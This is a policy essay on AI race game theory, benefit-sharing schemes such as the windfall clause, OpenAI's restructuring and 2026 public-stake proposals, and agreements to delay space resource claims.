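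### Two kinds of dilemma

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the US and the second is the payoff to China.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
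| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the US gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back if China holds back, and 1 by racing and nothing by holding back if China races. The US does better by racing in both cases. If China faces the same payoffs, both countries race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each country does better by holding back if the other does too. With the paper's payoffs, a country that races alone gets only 2.

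**Trust dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the US wants to hold back if China does, and to race only if China races. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If the US puts the chance that China will hold back at p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the US should hold back if p is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

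Sharing could change the first game too. If a country that raced alone had to hand over 3 of its 12 units, it would keep 9, which is less than the 10 it would get if neither side raced. The other side would get 3 by holding back and only 1 by joining the race. Neither side would want to race if both expected the winner to share.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the military dominance that makes winning attractive also makes racing dangerous, because a rival might attack first, the AI would be harder to control, and whoever controlled it could end American democracy. They base their payoffs on this argument, but they don't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and they assume that states mainly want to survive. A leader who wanted supremacy enough to accept the risks would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

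They also describe a case in which fear alone leads to a race. The US thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The US considers these outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds superintelligence itself.

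A promise to respect sovereignty could change that decision. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would expose the US to a 2% risk of losing everything to uncontrolled AI and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. The US would then be safer holding back if a believable promise made Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as losing control.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

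*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two self-interested countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each country either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which creates a 15% risk if it wins. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control does harm C. W is therefore the winner's advantage, and when W is 1 the winner takes everything. When technological uncertainty, σ, is high, cutting safety is less likely to decide who wins.

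For two equally capable countries, their formulas give the following limits.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if losing control costs at least | Each pauses even if its rival races if it costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, the countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, both pause without needing to trust each other.

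Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the first limit in half. This slightly exaggerates the effect of a sharing agreement, because in the model the loser gets an extra 0.3 without the winner giving anything up. If the winner instead gave the loser 15% of its prize, the gap between them would be the same, but the limit would be about 1.0.

The model also suggests that the country behind would be harder to restrain. Suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up. Lowering W to 0.7 means the trailing country would join a pause once that harm reaches 2.2, rather than 3.6. What an agreement offers the country that expects to lose therefore matters a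 great deal.

The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is milder than a permanent ban, because countries that pause can still go on to win safely. The model therefore compares careful with reckless development. The result also depends on governments regarding loss of control as much worse than defeat. If a government thought the two were equally bad, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, C would be 0 when the winner takes everything, and two equal rivals would race.

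Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year. But a leader can acknowledge a danger and still care more about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the US might start the race it fears.

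### What happened when people played it out

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the US, China and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policies and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

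In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop its rival from deploying the most advanced AI. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depended on an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Without one, the losing side could see its rival's success as a threat to its existence. The facilitators, who live in the UK and US, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western countries kept their autonomy.

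Players found such agreements hard to make and keep. Negotiations near the end of a game usually failed. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, and the facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

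These games are useful evidence about how agreements might fail, but weak evidence that sharing would prevent a race. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and they did not systematically compare games with and without sharing agreements. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the games provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. Players also knew when a game was about to end, so a team could cheat on the last turn without worrying about its reputation in later turns. Katzke and Futerman cite these games to support their claim that a losing country might attack, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

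### What the models leave out

Real governments may not know who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also not know that its rival has already broken into its systems. Roussel and colleagues assume that both sides know how far apart they are, but suspect that more uncertainty about this would make a pause easier to sustain. Tan expects better monitoring to calm a race at first, when it can show that neither side is close to deploying AGI. Near the end, monitoring could instead show a country that it is about to lose, which might lead it to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a sharing agreement.

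These models, like Moorhouse's, treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out party politics and elections. In Intelligence Rising, agreements often broke down after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The players had trouble switching between the two roles, so this may partly reflect how they imagined Republicans. But any country would want to know whether the other's next government would keep a promise that it might not have to fulfill for years.

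Most importantly, the calculations assume that the winner will pay. In the two-firm example, if each firm thinks there is only an 80% chance that a winner will honour the pledge, the chance of disaster is 18%, compared with zero with complete trust and 50% with no pledge. Doubt is much more damaging in Tan's model. If each country thinks there is an 80% chance that the winner will honour an equal split, the split is worth as much as a guaranteed 40% share. The countries in the example would then rush to deploy once AGI was worth more than 100. A country that planned to cheat but trusted its rival to pay would rush once AGI was worth more than 40.

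## What could companies and countries promise to share?

Doubt about whether the winner will keep its promise matters less if the parties hand over part of what they promised before anyone has won. If a company transfers stock today, for example, nobody has to trust it to do so later. But companies and countries can't deliver everything early, because some of what they could share doesn't exist yet.

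| What is shared | What the giver can deliver early | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Small regular payments | The large payments, which fall due only after the gains arrive |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies | Fair treatment of small shareholders by companies and courts |
| Computing power | Chips and data centres on the recipient's territory | Newer chips, spare parts and software |
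| Access to models | Copies that the recipient can run itself | Access to later and better models |
| Medicines and technologies | Licences, factories and training | Supplies of anything not yet invented |
| A say in decisions | Votes and seats on boards | Whether the real decisions keep going through those boards |
| Sovereignty | Little, beyond leaving the other country able to defend itself | Almost all of it |

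Money is easy to divide, but most of the money at stake has yet to be made. Shares avoid this problem because someone who owns a twentieth of a company today has a claim on a twentieth of its future profits, however large, unless the company issues new shares to other people. Computing power is physical, so an American company that gave Brazil a data centre on Brazilian soil could not easily take it back, though the chips would soon lose much of their value if the US kept making better ones. A guarantee of sovereignty is the hardest to deliver early because it is a promise about how the stronger country will act later, and making that promise believable is a separate problem.

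### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed proposal for companies. It proposes that an AI company sign a contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would spend the company's donations for the common good. The company would owe large sums only if it later became richer than any company in history.

The trigger is the company's annual profit before tax, measured as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a share because a profit that looks extraordinary today might be unremarkable in a much larger economy. In their proposal, a windfall begins at 1% of gross world product.

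The illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits within its band. The company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It pays 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

For example, they imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profits from AI in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

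The same schedule gives the following results in a world economy of $100 trillion, which is somewhat smaller than today's.

| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| $5 trillion | $809 billion | 16.2% |
| $10 trillion | $1.81 trillion | 18.1% |
| $50 trillion | $21.8 trillion | 43.6% |

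The total rises smoothly, so a company that earns more always keeps more and has no reason to hold its profits just below a threshold. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of world output. Apple's were about 0.06% in 2018. The researchers found no company in history whose profits had reached 1%.

The payments in the 1% band are tiny, but they have a legal purpose. A company that had paid them for years would find it hard to convince a court that it never meant the contract to be binding. The distributor would also get practice, and could debate how to spend the money while the amounts were still small.

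Even a company whose profits equaled world output would owe only about 47% of them under this schedule. That is less than the five ninths (about 56%) that the two firms in the earlier example had to pledge before they would stop cutting safety. A clause could therefore help the world's poor a great deal but do little to reduce racing. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the numbers only as a proof of concept, and a real clause could set higher rates.

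They also consider three other designs. A clause based on a company's stock market value would be harder to cheat, because a company that pushed its own value down would anger its shareholders. But the company might have to pay in years when it made no profit. A company could instead promise to issue new shares to a charity once its profits passed some level. Or companies with a better chance of a windfall could promise a smaller percentage of it, because the same promise costs them more in expectation.

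O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle who should receive the money. They consider the whole world the sensible default, but the distributor would still have to choose whether to pay every state equally, pay every person equally, or give more to the poorest. They suggest, among other things, letting ordinary people challenge the distributor in court. That would at least give someone outside the negotiations, such as the girl in the Azerbaijani village, a legal claim of her own.

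### Could a company sign, and would it want to?

A company's directors have a duty to act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgement and allow donations that might bring the company goodwill. The donations must be "reasonable", and judges take some guidance from federal tax law, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. A windfall clause, once triggered, could require donations well above that limit.

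They answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company makes it. They compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, though investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier that year. The options were probably reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, even though they look absurdly generous in hindsight.

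This argument depends heavily on timing. Suppose, to use made-up odds, that a company has a one in a thousand chance of owing $488 billion in 30 years. If it discounts future costs by 5% a year, the promise costs about $113 million today, which a large company could justify as public relations. If it instead has a 10% chance of owing the same amount in five years, the promise costs about $38 billion today. The legal case for signing gets weaker as the winner becomes easier to guess, and so does the case for insurance between rivals.

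Some companies now have more freedom to be generous. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. Under Chinese company law, businesses must "bear social responsibilities", though O'Keefe and colleagues describe this as an aspiration that courts don't enforce, and note that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

The Windfall Clause gives several reasons why a company might want to sign a commitment to share its windfall profits. Signing might improve its reputation with customers and with AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. The paper cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, although AI researchers with several job offers may not accept lower pay. Signing might also give politicians less reason to tax the company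 heavily or seize it, and if one country tried to nationalise it, other countries that expected a share of the windfall would object.

### Does the clause act too late?

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, objects that a windfall clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. In CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning describe a company with profits of 10% of world output, whose employees would decide how to divide a donation among billions of people, many of whom had lost their jobs to AI. They mistakenly put the donation at less than 2% of the company's profits. The schedule gives 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the profits. Their main objection, which doesn't depend on this figure, is that a company that rich would have enormous political power and might overturn or ignore the clause.

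They also doubt that governments would let any company get so far. The US broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked at under 2% of American GDP, and the British Crown eventually took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. These two points conflict, since one assumes that the company would be stronger than governments and the other that it would be weaker, but in either case the clause might never pay out.

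Huang and Manning prefer what they call predistribution, spreading the ability to benefit from AI before the wealth concentrates. Governments could help more people own shares in AI companies, for example by encouraging the companies to list on stock markets. Countries could pool computing power. Public money could steer AI towards education, health and farming, pay for internet connections in places without them, or favour tools that make workers more productive over tools that replace them. Developers could make new models work in more languages before releasing them.

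A defender of the clause can reply that signing it costs companies little now because it takes effect late. Most predistribution costs companies or taxpayers money immediately, so they have more reason to refuse. Some of it might also lose its value in the situation the clause is meant for. If AI comes to do nearly all work better than people, workers' skill with earlier AI tools would be worth little. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as one measure among many, and Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may be necessary too.

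That reply addresses the cost of acting early, but a company could still become powerful enough to refuse to pay. Shares are a better answer because they are cheap to give away while a company's success is uncertain, and they keep their value if AI replaces workers. Shareholders also get votes before the company becomes too powerful to restrain.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause in its structure. It began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. As O'Keefe and colleagues describe, investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

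OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring it announced on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that everyone with a stake now owns the same type of ordinary stock and shares proportionally in any increase in the company's value, which rules out a cap. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the change removed the "capped-profit" model.

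The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation can also appoint and replace the company's directors, and it will receive significant extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks.

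Replacing the cap on investors' returns with a fixed stake for the nonprofit gives the nonprofit, and so the public, more if OpenAI has ordinary success and less if it has a windfall. The real terms were more complicated, but suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-fold cap, and collected their returns before the nonprofit received anything. They could then take up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but a 26% stake gives it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, while the stake gives it $2.6 trillion plus whatever the extra shares are worth. In this example, the cap is better for the nonprofit once the total payout passes about $1.35 trillion.

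Investors had strong reasons to want the change. According to eWeek, SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring had not gone ahead. OpenAI also spent nearly a year in discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The company therefore renegotiated its promise rather than simply breaking it, but most of the people whom the cap might have benefited had no part in the talks. Anyone designing a windfall clause would need to decide who could agree to weaken it later.

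### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began to discuss giving the public a share of the companies. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed paying citizens dividends from AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The Decoder reported that the paper also argued that access to AI should count as a basic requirement for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so they are suggestions to governments and do not commit OpenAI to anything.

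Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to a June 2026 article in Fortune. A public fund would hold the shares, which Sanders's office valued at $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American a little over $1,000 annually.

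A company with $2 trillion in profits in a $100 trillion world economy would owe $209 billion under the illustrative windfall clause. If the company paid out all its profits as dividends, Sanders's fund would get $1 trillion. The fund would also receive its shares immediately, while the company would owe nothing under the clause until it made those profits.

The bill would create a different concentration of power, however. A commission of seven people would vote the public's shares in every leading American AI company. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that would harm the public. But a president who gained control of it would have great influence over the industry, which is close to the danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse want factions to guard against.

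About seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in a study that companies or shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

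OpenAI has discussed giving up a much smaller stake voluntarily. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases that value on the company's latest valuation. The stake is worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5% of it a year would give each person about $6. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to hand over similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

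President Trump has been open to the idea without committing to it. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying in June that it would be "a beautiful thing" to make the public partners in AI. By autumn he had ruled out nationalising the leading companies. Asked in an interview published on 1 October why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in that company.

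Public stakes in AI companies could discourage governments from regulating them. Axios notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If the stake were small, the public could lose more from weaker regulation than it gained from the shares.

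These schemes also share AI's benefits only among Americans. They would protect an American worker whose employer replaced her with AI, but they would give China no reason to slow down. A US government that owned half of its AI companies might care more about beating China's. Shares could help with international insurance only if foreigners held them too. For example, the US and China could each give the other a stake in their leading AI companies, but if either government seized those shares back, no higher court could overrule it.

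### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things countries could share with one another. The first is the resources needed to develop AI, including computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. The second is access to finished AI systems. The third is money, which might come from company profits or tax revenue.

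Some people want to share these things to reduce poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the $488 billion from the windfall example would give each of them about $700 a year. Others want poorer countries to control their own technology instead of depending on foreign companies. Governments with leading AI companies may want to share in order to, for example, win allies, open markets or persuade other countries to follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues observe that Trump administration officials have supported spreading American AI abroad to counter the influence of adversaries.

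The reason for sharing affects what a country should offer. Cash could help poor families quickly but would leave their country as dependent on foreign AI as before. Computing power and training would do more for its independence but take longer to reduce poverty. If the aim is to enforce safety rules, the giver needs something it can withhold from countries that break them. But being able to withhold it would also let the giver demand favours unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing.

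Markets might spread some of AI's benefits without any agreement. ChatGPT and its main competitors were already available in most countries when Dennis and colleagues wrote. But a chatbot is of little use to someone without a computer or reliable internet, and some economic studies suggest that rich countries will gain more from AI, or gain sooner. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that rivalry between the US and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread around the world. Neither country is likely to share much that it thinks might help the other.

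Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for digital infrastructure and for AI applications that help poorer countries develop. They suggest discussing larger schemes in a dedicated forum, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This is sensible for development, but it leaves out the hardest case, an agreement between the US and China. Both already have digital infrastructure, and each would want something from the other that affected the balance of power.

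### Sharing access without spreading danger

The most valuable thing a leading country could share is access to its best AI, but the same AI might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Dennis and colleagues list this risk among the main difficulties of sharing, and also warn that sharing could make competition more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest precautions when they are closely matched and know each other's abilities, so giving a rival chips or training methods could increase the danger by narrowing the leader's advantage. Giving the rival money would do this only if the rival spent it on AI.

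A developer can limit the danger by keeping the model on its own computers and letting others use it over the internet. It can then refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But a recipient that wants insurance against losing an AI race would find this access almost worthless, because the winner could withdraw it as soon as the race was over.

A recipient that gets its own copy of the model can keep using it whatever the developer does later, but it can also remove the safeguards. If the developer publishes the model, nobody can recall all the copies. Releasing a sufficiently dangerous model would itself be an irreversible action, so a country that had promised both to share its AI and to refrain from irreversible actions might be unable to keep both promises.

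Sharing what AI produces avoids much of this conflict. A country could give others a cancer drug without giving them the model that designed it, which might also be able to design a poison. Licences and local factories would let the recipients keep making the drug if relations broke down. But they would still depend on the leading country for the next drug, so this arrangement would satisfy a country that wanted better health more than one that wanted independence. It also wouldn't protect a rival from military domination.

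### A precedent from influenza

Vaccine makers have already promised to share products that don't exist yet. The arrangement began with a dispute over samples of H5N1 bird flu. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending its samples to the laboratory network of the World Health Organization (WHO). Companies used such samples to develop vaccines, and Indonesia expected that in a pandemic it would be unable to get the vaccines developed from its own samples.

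The next pandemic, the H1N1 swine flu of 2009, showed that this fear was reasonable. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine when the virus spread. WHO eventually delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but most arrived in 2010, after the main wave had passed in much of the world.

In May 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in which countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A vaccine or drug manufacturer that wants the samples must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, or reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. WHO may negotiate a different figure, between 5% and 20%. Similar options cover antiviral drugs, and a manufacturer can also license its technology to producers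 in developing countries.

The vaccine commitments apply to production in "real time", so WHO receives its share as the doses leave the factory. If manufacturers together make 100 million doses a week and each donates 10%, WHO gets 10 million doses in the first week. If they had promised to donate 10% after filling their other orders, poor countries might have to wait until the pandemic was over. A promise to share AI could use the same rule. A country might reserve a tenth of its computing power for others from the day it passed some threshold, instead of promising a tenth of its wealth at the end of an intelligence explosion.

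Companies that use the laboratory network also together contribute about $28 million a year. This is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, but it pays for laboratories and planning before one starts. Like the 1% band of the windfall clause, it also gets participants used to the arrangement while little is at stake.

The bargain worked because Indonesia had something manufacturers needed, much as the countries in the chip supply chain have something AI developers need today. Flu viruses keep changing, so manufacturers will always need new samples, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the countries that provide them. But a country with superintelligence might soon be able to make everything it needs itself.

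No flu pandemic has tested these contracts since 2011. They did not cover the covid-19 pandemic because it was not influenza, which shows how easily an agreement about one kind of event can fail to cover the next. The contracts also bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where the factories are. In 2009 Australia made the vaccine company CSL meet Australian needs before it exported doses to the US. A government could likewise make an AI company meet domestic needs before it provided the computing power it had promised to foreigners.

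WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It set a target for participating manufacturers to provide 20% of their real-time production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but left the details to a later annex. The United States, home to some of the world's largest vaccine makers, had already withdrawn from the negotiations.

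## Could the settlement of space be put off by agreement?

Governments could also agree to leave some things unclaimed for a while. Space is the largest example, and no country has yet taken a significant part of it. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, William MacAskill gives two reasons to delay mining and settling space on a large scale. A country that took the solar system's resources first could dominate all the others, and how countries divided up other stars could shape the distant future.

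### Why delay might matter

The Sun's output is about a billion times what reaches Earth, so a country that captured a millionth of that output would have over a thousand times as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth. It could do this without attacking anyone or taking anything its rivals already had.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to the growth of Russia, a modest regional power in the mid-1500s. Russia increased its territory fiftyfold by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The advantage in weapons was temporary, but Russia is still powerful today largely because of the land. Latecomers to space would be further handicapped by having to lift everything out of Earth's gravity, while the leader would already have factories on the Moon or the asteroids.

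MacAskill adds that leaving space alone would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. An economy that doubled every year would take about 30 years to grow by that much. A ban on using space resources would therefore cut off the last and largest part of an industrial explosion but would not slow the part on Earth.

The argument about the distant future depends on resources outside the solar system, which make up almost everything people might eventually use. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. They see no obvious reason why a probe that could start a civilisation would have to weigh more than about ten grams. Two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of a million human brains and the genomes of 10,000 species. At 99% of the speed of light, probes would reach the ten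 nearest star systems in around a decade.

The first division of the stars might also be permanent, because settlers could surround their star systems with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. But this is speculation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

An agreement might need separate rules for the solar system and for other stars, because a country could still take all the asteroids under a ban on interstellar probes, and could still send out a few small probes under a limit on asteroid mining.

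### What the law allows now

Most space law comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the US, Russia, China and more than 100 other countries have joined. The treaty bars countries from claiming any part of space as territory by any means, including declaring sovereignty and using or occupying a place. It also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a country can't easily avoid the ban by having a company claim the Moon on its behalf.

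The treaty leaves unclear whether a company can own what it digs up. Those who favor ownership often compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches but not the ocean. The comparison works well for small projects, because a company that took a few tonnes of ice from the Moon would leave plenty for everyone else. But if it took an entire asteroid apart and sold the pieces, owning the material would amount to owning the asteroid.

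MacAskill wants experts in space law to settle which private uses would break the treaty while those uses are still small, and to choose rules that would still work well on a much larger scale. He also points out that the treaty repeatedly mentions "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the other bodies were an afterthought, even though they contain vastly more resources than the Moon.

The 1979 Moon Agreement is much stricter. It makes the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system the "common heritage of mankind", and its members must set up an international system to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. But the agreement had only 17 members after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and the US, Russia and China have never joined. It also does not apply outside the solar system.

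The US has moved in the opposite direction. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell resources they extract in space, while declaring that the US was not claiming sovereignty over anything there. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the US and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring space. Signatories accept that extracting resources is not in itself a national claim to territory. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). China and Russia have not signed.

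Because so many governments accept private extraction, it would now be difficult to persuade a court or the United Nations that the 1967 treaty already forbids it. Countries that wanted to delay large-scale mining would probably need a new agreement.

### Rules that countries could adopt

MacAskill lists several forms an agreement could take. The simplest is a ban on owning or using certain resources, but this would also stop harmless projects, such as making rocket fuel from lunar ice. Countries could instead require international approval before anyone claimed or used space resources. This would let useful projects go ahead, but if every major power had a veto, each could hold up the others' projects to win concessions on other issues.

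Countries could agree to cap how much they take from space. For example, they could limit their combined use of solar energy in space to the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth. People currently use about 20 terawatts of energy, and Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the cap would let the world's energy use grow more than 8,000-fold while leaving almost all of the Sun's output unclaimed. The countries would also have to divide the allowance among themselves, because if the US, for example, took all of it, it could still dominate everyone else.

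MacAskill also suggests rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. This would let companies carry on as usual until then. But the 1% threshold might be a poor measure of the danger. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion, so the threshold would be a little over $1 trillion. *AI+ Space*, from the American think tank SCSP, cites projections that space products and services will be a trillion-dollar market by the end of this decade. Much of that money comes from services such as satellite communications and navigation, so the rules might take effect soon after 2030 even if nobody had mined anything in space.

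The rules could also start too late. MacAskill discusses an economy that doubles every six months. At that rate, the space economy would grow from 1% of Earth's present economy to 100% in a little over three years. Countries that waited for the threshold before working out the details might still be negotiating when one of them overtook the rest. It might be better to measure the energy and materials that each country uses beyond Earth orbit, and settle the rules in advance.

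MacAskill's most modest idea is to add a clause to new space laws and treaties that leaves travel beyond the solar system, and any claim to own things there, to be decided internationally. Another version would allow such travel only if inspectors had verified that it was for science. Some exception like this would be needed because scientists already send probes out of the solar system, including the two Voyagers launched in 1977. He thinks an advocate could get the clause adopted without much opposition. No company expects to make money from other stars soon, so agreeing today would mean giving up almost nothing.

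All of these rules could expire after a fixed period unless countries renewed them. That would make them easier to accept, but countries might spend the period preparing to grab resources on the day the rules ended.

### The American lead

An agreement on space would have to satisfy the US, which is far ahead in space launches. SpaceX made 168 launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried over 70% of the payload that reached orbit, according to the space news site Behind the Black. The company makes five out of every six American launches, according to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*.

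The lead could soon grow. SpaceX is developing Starship, a fully reusable rocket that should carry at least 150 tonnes. In a November 2026 podcast episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why Starship could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that the closest competitors are three to five years behind. China doesn't expect to fly its comparable rocket, the Long March 9, before 2030.

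China has made progress since that estimate. In the summer of 2026 it recovered a booster from an orbital rocket for the first time, on the first flight of the Long March 10B. The Chinese company LandSpace recovered one a few weeks later. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026) adds that in the same week as LandSpace's success, President Trump signed a policy meant to make over 1,000 launches and re-entries a year possible by 2030.

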